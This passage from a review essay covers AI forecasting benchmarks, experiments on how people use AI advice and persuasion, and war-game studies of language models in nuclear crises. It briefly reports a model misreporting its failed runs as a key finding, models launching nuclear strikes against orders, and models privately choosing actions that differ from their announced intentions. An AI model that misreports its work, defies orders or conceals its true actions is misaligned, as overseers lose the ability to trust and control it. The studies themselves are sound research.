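The alternative is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute does this with ForecastBench, which has a new round of questions every two weeks. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes two types of question. "Dataset" questions come from templates applied to public statistics, such as stock prices or counts of violent incidents. "Market" questions come from websites where people bet on or forecast events.

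The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the superforecasters still led in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 to GPT-4.5's 0.101. By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed, and the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system, from the startup Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from them, though with lower p-values (0.14 to 0.16). These results are consistent with equal skill but don't prove it.

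The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the superforecasters and the newest AI systems answered different questions. It adjusts the scores for difficulty, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do better by discussing questions and revising their answers. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment has a stake in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

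A more serious problem is that forecasters can see the current market price when they answer market questions. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August 2026, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than they would have by copying that price, and none demonstrably did better. An AI system and a superforecaster can get similar scores because both stay close to the price. *Beyond Brier* (2026), a company's preprint, estimates that leading models add almost nothing to a market price, while superforecasters added much more in the one round with human data, though one round is thin evidence for such a large difference.

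AI does better on dataset questions, which have no market price to copy. In July, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary list for these questions. These questions suit software because answering them mostly means looking up past figures and working out how often they change. ForecastBench's best evidence of independent skill therefore comes from its most formulaic questions. Evidence about one-off events, where judgment matters more, has to come from other sources.

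### Six seasons of bots against professionals

Metaculus has compared bots with its professional forecasters since 2024. Both answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Typical questions from spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

Metaculus then combines the forecasts of the ten leading bots into one team forecast and does the same for ten professionals. Its scores use logarithms of the probabilities. For example, if an event happens, a team that gave it a 61% chance beats a team that gave it 50% by about 20 points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average score per question in each season:

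| Season | Bot team against professionals | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement until 2026, when the professionals' lead almost disappeared. That summer, the professionals led by 0.26 points, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). A forecaster would gain about that much by giving a probability of 50.1% instead of 50% to an event that then happens.

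Metaculus reports that in the spring season the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on the rest, though the samples were small. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37, less than half as wide as in the second quarter of 2025, with nearly the same number of questions. The two teams' scores must therefore have become more alike on individual questions, as well as on average.

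Individual bots remained weaker than individual professionals. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, four did.

### How AI won a contest and tied another

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to both people and AI systems. It has about fifty questions a season, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by the writer Scott Alexander. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and an AI system from the startup Preseen came third. An AI system won the cup for the first time that summer, and another came second, as AFP reported in October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

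This is consistent with the tie in the other summer comparison, and with the four professionals who beat every bot there, because the cup ranks individuals by their total points, and the top of such a ranking depends heavily on luck. If ten AI systems and ten people were the only serious contenders and were all equally skilled, AI would take both top places about 24% of the time. The team comparison averages out much of this luck.

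The contests also had different human entrants. Metaculus picks its professionals for their records, while anyone can enter the cup, and the best professionals may not have entered it. Rank in the cup also depends on how many questions an entrant answers. In the summer 2025 cup, one of Metaculus' simple bots came 37th of 551 entrants, and also 37th of the 51 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Everyone who beat it was therefore among those 51. Answering that many questions is less work for a bot than for a person with a job.

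Contest entrants also have an incentive to gamble. Many outcomes in a given year depend on the same few events, such as an election. An entrant who bets everything on one result will either do very badly or finish ahead of more careful rivals. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted structuring answers to maximize the chance of winning. Nobody has shown that the winning AI systems did this, but a winner's score probably overstates its skill.

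The cup is still good evidence that the best AI systems rank with the best human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI held five of the top ten places in a competition that draws hundreds of people, as of August 20, before it ended. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

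### Long horizons and questions about choices

Good results on contest questions may not carry over to the questions that leaders face. The 2021 agenda concerned forecasts months or years ahead, but the questions in Metaculus' spring season all had answers within about five months of the start. ForecastBench includes horizons of up to ten years, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes, but nobody can score a ten-year forecast from 2024 until 2034, when the model that made it will be long obsolete.

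Contest questions also need an answer that everyone will accept, so they can cover whether OpenAI will file to go public but not whether a treaty will make a region more stable. The selection of topics is uneven as well. Of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, Paleka and colleagues count 3,353 on security and defense, a subject relevant to the agenda. But 3,220 of these security and defense questions come from a single database of conflicts and follow a few templates, such as whether violence in a region will increase.

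Leaders often need to know what will happen if they do one thing instead of another. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judges that AI equals or surpasses top human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists these conditional forecasts among the abilities researchers still have to test. They are difficult to score because only one of the possibilities happens. If a government imposes sanctions, nobody can check a forecast of what would have happened without them. Even when the condition comes true, a forecast may be right without capturing the effect of the decision. For example, wars might be more common after sanctions because governments impose sanctions when war is already likely.

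### Rare events

Tests are least informative about the rare disasters that the agenda was most meant to prevent. Suppose each of many crises has a 5% chance of leading to war. A forecaster who correctly says 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, and one who always says 0% has an expected score of 0.05. The second misses every war, but its expected score is only 0.0025 worse. The logarithmic score is much harsher, since it gives an infinite penalty when an event that was forecast at 0% happens.

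This weakness made early language models look better than they were. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, found that models tended to guess that most events would not happen. In many collections of questions that guess is usually correct, but it takes no insight. Metaculus likewise instructs its own bots, in their prompt, to favor the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound advice for a contest with fifty questions on ordinary subjects, but it could fail badly during rapid change.

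No scoring method can make up for a lack of data. Suppose a system gives each of 100 independent crises a 1% chance of war when the true chance is 3%. There would still be at most one war about 19% of the time, so the system could easily appear to be right. Telling good forecasts of rare events from bad ones takes hundreds of comparable cases, and there haven't been hundreds of nuclear crises.

### When forecasters share their errors

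Combining forecasts improves accuracy because forecasters make different mistakes. If ten forecasters make equally large, independent errors, averaging their forecasts cuts the typical squared error by 90%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging cuts it by only 36%, and increasing the number of forecasters to a hundred raises the reduction to just 40%.

Bots are likely to make the same mistakes because they rely on a handful of language models and often use the same news services. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the top ten did. In the human crowd on Metaculus, by contrast, adding weaker forecasters helped. Metaculus attributes the larger bot team's worse result to the lower skill of the lower-ranked bots. Shared errors may also contribute, because more than a third of the bots in the spring season were Metaculus'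 own and used essentially the same prompt. Nobody has determined how much of the result each explanation accounts for.

Governments might not notice the problem if several ministries consult different products built on the same model, because the products' agreement could look like independent confirmation. The maker of one strong bot in the spring contest included xAI's model Grok partly because its errors correlated only weakly with those of the other models. A government could similarly choose systems that disagree for good reasons and keep some human forecasters who haven't seen the AI's answer.

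### Whether AI has reached the accuracy goal

AI has reached the 2021 goal for one large class of questions, those that have a clear answer within a few months. By 2026, the best systems could forecast these answers about as well as the best people. They take minutes, whereas a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. In 2024, Phan and colleagues had quoted the election forecaster Nate Silver's guess that superhuman forecasting was 15 or 20 years away.

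Hendrycks and colleagues, however, hoped for forecasts more accurate than people's, so matching people falls short of their goal. There is fairly good evidence that AI is better on questions about regular statistics, where many systems rank above the superforecasters. On one-off political events, AI and the best human forecasters perform too similarly to tell which is better. AI remains largely untested at forecasting several years ahead, predicting the effects of a decision and predicting rare disasters, and people have no proven record on most of these either. A government can't yet use a contest score to judge how much to trust an AI forecast of whether a border clash will become a war this month.

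## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

An accurate forecast improves a decision only if the decision-maker uses it well. Researchers study this by giving people different advisers, or none, and comparing their decisions.

### Forecasting with an assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 online volunteers forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. The control group had a chatbot running an older, weaker model that was instructed not to give forecasts. The other two groups had GPT-4 Turbo. In one group it was instructed to work like a superforecaster, for example by starting from base rates, and in the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates.

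Errors were 24% smaller with the superforecasting assistant than in the control group, and 28% smaller with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant, even though the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the superforecasting assistant.

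One question explains much of the puzzle. It asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, and many participants may have entered something closer to Bitcoin's price, which is a far smaller number. The overconfident assistant pushed people toward huge numbers, which happened to help. The table shows errors with and without that question, measured against the spread of the control group's errors:

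| Assistant | Average person, all questions | Average person, without Bitcoin | Group's median forecast, without Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Without the Bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant still made the average person more accurate, but it nearly doubled the error of the group's median forecast. Both can happen when an assistant pushes people's forecasts in the same direction. If the right answer is 100 and three people guess 50, 100 and 180, their average error is 43 and their median is exactly right. If an assistant that forecasts too high moves their guesses to 125, 130 and 135, their average error falls to 30, but their median is now off by 30. This is a plausible explanation, since the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were too high on every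 question. It is tentative because Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop the Bitcoin question after seeing the data.

The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that either assistant was better than having no assistant. The researchers removed the most extreme 5% of errors at each end in every group, although they had planned to do this only in the control group. Otherwise a few enormous answers would have dominated the averages, but removing them may have excluded the people whom bad advice hurt most.

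The benefit was about the same for better and worse forecasters. Schoenegger and colleagues warned that the benefit might not last, citing chess, where a human partner made a difference for about ten years before programs became much stronger than people. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-term questions, so an ordinary volunteer who adjusts an AI's forecast may well make it worse. A repeat of the experiment with current models should therefore include the AI's unedited forecasts as a further comparison.

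### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Psychologists call over-reliance on machines "automation bias" and under-reliance "algorithm aversion", and both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the operators' practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely. In 1988, the combat system of the warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

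Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both mistakes on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an airplane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

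People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this bias leveled off among those with the most background. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officials worse at using it. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly, so the highest scores for AI background mostly reflect how much people had heard about AI and used it.

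*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants in the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier airplanes, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for sex, age, background in AI and skill at the task. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to the cadets.

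The cadets' training may not explain the difference in results, because the groups also differed in other ways. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, about what guessing would give, and a gap that large is difficult to adjust for.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion is more common than automation bias. The 45% figure probably overstates aversion because it seems to include trials in which the AI's advice matched the participant's first answer. A participant who was right, received matching advice and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The analysis covers 1,592 trials from the public, close to the total of about 1,560 easy trials with AI advice that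 the design would have produced (702 people, five trials each, with AI advice in four ninths of them).

The evidence supports the 2021 warning about over-reliance fairly well. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with tools that were consistently accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. In Bono's trial of phishing triage, wrong verdicts from the AI led professional analysts to miss far more malicious emails. The cadets' results suggest that over-reliance is not inevitable, but they could check the advice by looking at the picture again, which nobody can do with a forecast of war.

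Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that the way a forecasting tool presents its data could encourage risk-taking. None of these experiments tests that, because participants only gave a number, named an airplane or judged an email. To test it, researchers could show people the same accurate forecast in different forms, such as "a 5% chance of war" and "a 95% chance of peace", and then have them choose between a cautious action and a bold one.

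### Considerations that would change a decision

The agenda also asked for systems that raise crucial considerations, but it didn't include a test for them. Researchers could create one by planting a crucial fact in a case file. For example, a file on whether to evacuate a town below a damaged dam could mention only in an appendix that the one road out floods first. The researchers would then count how many people notice this and change their plan, with and without an AI adviser. Some files should contain no decisive fact, because otherwise an adviser that always finds a reason to change course would get a perfect score. This test can't measure whether AI finds considerations that every expert has missed, because the researchers have to think of the fact themselves.

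The closest evidence comes from tests of AI on research work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models its staff's tasks and graded them as it would an employee. The best models met 65% of the requirements. They suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

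Epoch AI tested six newer models in November, and none met its standard on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Trouble picking out key findings is a more serious weakness in an adviser to political leaders than reusing ideas. A fact that every specialist knows can still be crucial to a minister. If the adviser lists 40 true considerations in no useful order and the minister reads five, the minister has only a one in eight chance of seeing the crucial one.

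Finding considerations that are new to everyone is harder. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement from the human researchers' method. In a larger experiment, described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work over twelve weeks. They reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. An AI adviser may therefore be most useful as a critic of a plan that people have already made, though a plan for a naval blockade can't be checked by running code.

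The Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit that helps start new organizations, ran a fellowship on AI for human reasoning in 2025, in which participants built prototypes. Forethought, a research nonprofit, has argued for speeding up AI tools that help people form accurate beliefs and coordinate, partly because such tools would be most valuable if they arrived before more dangerous AI abilities. The case for any particular tool still depends on trials that compare decisions made with and without it.

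### The same ability can inform or mislead

A crucial consideration is useful only if it changes someone's mind, and AI has become good at persuading people. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with specific evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average compared with people who chatted about something else, and the effect lasted at least two months. The exact figure needs some caution because, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on persuasion research, a flaw was later found in the team's analysis.

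*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved people's views about 5 points more than the experts did, and was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. Its main advantage was supplying more information faster. Huxiu reports that the AI was only as persuasive as people when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies.

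Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that in a study of US voters, talking with a chatbot for about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. The chatbots used both real and fabricated facts.

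The Oxford researcher Felix Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026). The distinction is sound, but inspecting reasons takes time. If a chatbot makes 30 factual claims in ten minutes and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes an hour. Few people will do that, so most have to trust whoever built and instructed the chatbot. The method that weakened conspiracy beliefs also works with false claims, as long as they sound equally specific.

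Telling people that they are dealing with AI may not help. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policies shifted views by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued with every participant, but some thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assumed that an AI's opinion was fixed, so they saw no point in arguing. An official who saw no point in arguing with an AI adviser would skip the objections that might expose a mistake.

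Chatbots change opinions much less when people aren't deliberately debating them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

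The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. Huxiu mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, although a one-point shift would be hard to notice in an election. The result is less reassuring about advisers, because a minister who asks an AI about sanctions every morning has chosen to have the conversation and may be closer to the situation that produced the 21-point effect.

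All these studies measure how far people's opinions moved. To find out whether AI informs people, researchers would need to use questions with known answers and randomly assign the AI to argue for a right or wrong answer. A good adviser would move people toward the right answer more easily than away from it.

### From volunteers to leaders

AI advice could influence leaders either less or more than it influenced these volunteers. Leaders often have firm views and expert staff, so one conversation should move them less than it moves someone who has hardly thought about the subject. But they also face more decisions than they can study, so they have little time to check an adviser's answers.

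Officials also get little feedback. Volunteers who identify airplanes in practice rounds learn at once which answers were wrong, but a president may face only a few serious crises in a term and never learn what would have happened after a different choice. The cadets adjusted their trust in the adviser when they heard how thoroughly it had been tested. Officials could do the same if they had test results for the kind of decision they face.

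Institutions can correct individual mistakes, for example by keeping some assessments independent of the AI, but they can also multiply them. A ministry might require staff to follow the AI unless they can justify an exception. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures demanding more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants could cause harm even if no individual operator is biased.

Longer trials inside governments could measure some of this. For example, a health ministry could give an AI adviser to randomly chosen regional teams for a year, then compare how much vaccine they waste and how often they run out with the results of the other teams. Such a trial would include repeated use, real consequences and the habits of an organization, though a team that orders vaccine well with AI might still handle a military crisis badly.

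## Simulated crises and the use of AI in military command

In their 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues most wanted to improve decisions made in military crises. They argued that leaders make their most pivotal decisions in crises, and that future crises may be as risky as those of the Cold War because countries are building AI into weapons. They wanted tools that would help prevent inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows although neither side wants it to.

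Two Cold War episodes show what such tools would have to do. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge the report, but what he mainly lacked was information. He correctly called it a false alarm, which the satellites had caused by mistaking sunlight on clouds for missile launches. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy mainly benefited from having time. Many of his advisers at first favored an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but after days of discussion he chose a naval blockade.

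Evidence about AI advisers in crises comes from simulations and from what armed forces disclose about their own tests. Real crises are hard to learn from because serious ones are rare, governments keep the records secret for years, and a peaceful ending doesn't show whether a tool helped.

### Models that play the leader

Most simulations show how a language model behaves when it makes the decisions itself. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of a model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The countries could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored actions by severity, with −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 28 for non-nuclear violence and 60 for nuclear attacks.

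GPT-3.5 escalated the most. In a scenario with no initial conflict, its average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and about one in 500 of its actions was nuclear. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 itself and Claude 2 never used them.

The scores measure danger poorly, because 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike. In the scenario without initial conflict, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 but never chose a violent action, while Llama 2 averaged 4.4 and occasionally used nuclear weapons.

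*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI models with national security experts in a war game. In the game, 48 teams of experts, 214 people in all, advised the US president on a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, and the models simulated similar teams. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5's rate of choosing them did not differ statistically significantly from the experts'. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. A sample of 48 teams could be too small to detect moderate differences.

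The models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices but not in others. All three more often chose to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often chose to let a new AI weapon help with targeting. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices, so these models would have been poor stand-ins for particular leaders.

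### What newer models do

All of those models are now obsolete, but later ones also escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study of 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1. Models in the study launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI tested models with short questions instead of long games. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on what a named country should do, using 400 scenarios that experts wrote about matters such as border disputes and alliances. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force less often than Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model. The models were generally readier to recommend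 escalation to the United States and the United Kingdom than to China or Russia. When the only choices were to use force or not, three of the seven models recommended force to the first two countries more than half of the time.

The same group then tested eight newer models on nuclear policy in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), using 151 scenarios and asking each version of a question five times. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. This time the models recommended nuclear threats or use least often for the United States (10%) and most often for North Korea (31%). This difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

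The answers were also unstable. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions about escalation. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Officials would not notice this if they asked only once, and could pick the answer they preferred if they kept asking. If a model has a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time, there is a 67% chance that it will do so at least once in five independent attempts.

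In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play whole crises against each other, because short questions can't show how a crisis develops. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once, and random accidents sometimes made a move more aggressive than the model had chosen.

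At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident worsened an already extreme move. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The 95% figure conflicts less with the nuclear benchmark's 2% than it seems to, because a long game gives the models many chances to launch a nuclear strike. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of the games would include at least one, and with a 10% chance nearly all of them would. A model that looks safe on single questions could still be dangerous in charge of a long crisis. Payne's scenarios also included incentives to escalate,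 such as a warning to one side that its opportunity might not come again.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a scenario that encouraged a nuclear strike even more. Nine models advised a country on the last move of a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, launching them guaranteed victory, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or morality. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of trials in English and in none in Japanese. An explicit instruction to reason in English raised the rate to 93%.

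GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, with very different results:

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country that must win by a set turn | Every game |
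| Touchent | Recommend the last move, when a strike guarantees victory | 93–100% of trials |

The deadline may not fully explain the difference within Payne's study, because the games with deadlines also involved different crises. But the table shows why an army can't judge from a single score whether a model is cautious. A useful test would use the same instructions, documents and time pressure as the real job. It would also use current models, since all three studies used models older than the leading ones of late 2026.

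### Leaders who receive AI advice

None of these simulations shows what a human leader does with a model's advice. Rivera and colleagues worried that officials might carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would in practice leave the model in charge. How much a model's tendencies matter depends on how often leaders follow its advice. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 crises where the leader would not otherwise have made one. A leader who follows one in ten of the recommendations makes 2 extra threats, and one who follows eight in ten makes 16.

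The closest evidence on this comes from experiments in which civilians and West Point cadets identified airplanes with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' results as a sign that training can reduce biases that research on crises often treats as fixed. But the participants had no staff to consult and faced no opponent who reacted to their decisions, whereas a commander in a crisis usually has both.

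The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' game worked in teams and faced an opponent. They received no advice from AI but had to recommend rules for using an AI weapon. Some teams were told that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, with no detectable effect on their decisions. The cadets, by contrast, relied less on an adviser that was still in testing. The study had 48 teams, which may have been too few to detect an effect of accuracy. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that officials will adjust their trust in a system when a briefing mentions its error rate.

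### What the US military has tested

Hendrycks and colleagues cited a US military exercise as a sign that some forecasts were starting to use machine learning. US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending North America, led the exercise, the third Global Information Dominance Experiment (GIDE), from July 8 to 15, 2021, according to The Watch's *USNORTHCOM spearheads ‘leap forward’ in information dominance, integrated deterrence* (2021). In the last stage, a Pentagon tool called Matchmaker generated options for deterring a crisis or defending in a conflict, according to Air University, an Air Force institution. The exercise used real military assets and representative threats.

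The Pentagon's AI office and the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran the sixth experiment in the series in June and July 2023, according to CDAO's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Sixth Global Information Dominance Experiment* (2023). MeriTalk describes GIDE as a recurring 90-day event and reports that the AI office started a spin-off to fix problems with combining data that can keep operators from making full use of the tools. The experiments contribute to CJADC2, a larger program that connects sensors and command systems and, according to the Department of War, gives commanders a clearer picture of what is happening.

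Project Maven, which Rivera and colleagues called the Pentagon's most prominent AI tool, analyzes images and video from drones and can identify possible targets. It affects commanders' choices by influencing which targets they see. The Pentagon also tested five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict in 2023, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Rivera and colleagues. By early 2025, the Air Force had a system called NIPRGPT that let its members experiment with such models, according to Jensen and colleagues.

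In a two-week experiment in Las Vegas in 2026, people worked in teams with several AI tools. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a colonel who called the experiment a critical step toward "decision advantage" because the tools could speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

Most of these accounts come from the organizations that run the programs. They are good evidence that commanders have been trying AI tools since at least 2021, but a general's praise can't show that the tools led to better decisions than a staff would have made without them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen and colleagues note in their nuclear benchmark. These promises still allow AI to be used in the analysis those humans receive.

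### More information or less time to think

AI could make leaders calmer by giving them more information sooner. Suppose a commander has ten minutes to respond to a missile warning and the staff needs eight to check it, which leaves two to think. If AI cuts the checking to one minute, the commander has nine minutes to think. A quick comparison with other sensors would have helped Petrov.

Rivera and colleagues also mention the argument that AI makes less emotional decisions than people do. Being less emotional may not be an advantage in a nuclear crisis. Earlier war games that relied heavily on computers led to more nuclear use, and Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1962.

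The opposing argument is that armed forces will use the saved minutes to act sooner. Henley's article starts from the premise that US forces "must make decisions faster than any adversary". According to NORTHCOM, the commander in charge of the second GIDE experiment gave "decision superiority" as one of its aims. The 2021 agenda aimed instead to prevent inadvertent escalation, which depends on how calm both sides are. A country that expects its rival to decide in one minute may feel it can't spend nine minutes thinking, or may authorize junior officers to fire.

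Payne cites a similar warning from the researcher James Johnson that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signaling that keeps relations between nuclear rivals stable. The recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis run to 43 hours. AI could have given them better information, but it could also have produced, on the first morning, a convincing plan for an air strike.

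A war game with human experts could help show whether AI steadies decisions or mainly shortens the time to think. Researchers would randomly give an AI adviser to both sides, one side or neither, and start some games with a false alarm. If AI steadies decisions, teams that have it should attack less often after false alarms without missing more real attacks. If it mainly shortens the time to think, teams with AI should act sooner and discuss less, and teams without it should also rush when they know their opponent has it.

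The experiment would need about 400 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if AI cut the share of teams that attacked after a false alarm from 20% to 10%. That is over eight times as many teams as Lamparth and colleagues had. Armed forces could add evidence from exercises they already hold, such as GIDE, by recording when each warning and recommendation arrived, when the commander decided and whether the advice changed the decision.

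## Games and simulations of cooperation among AI agents

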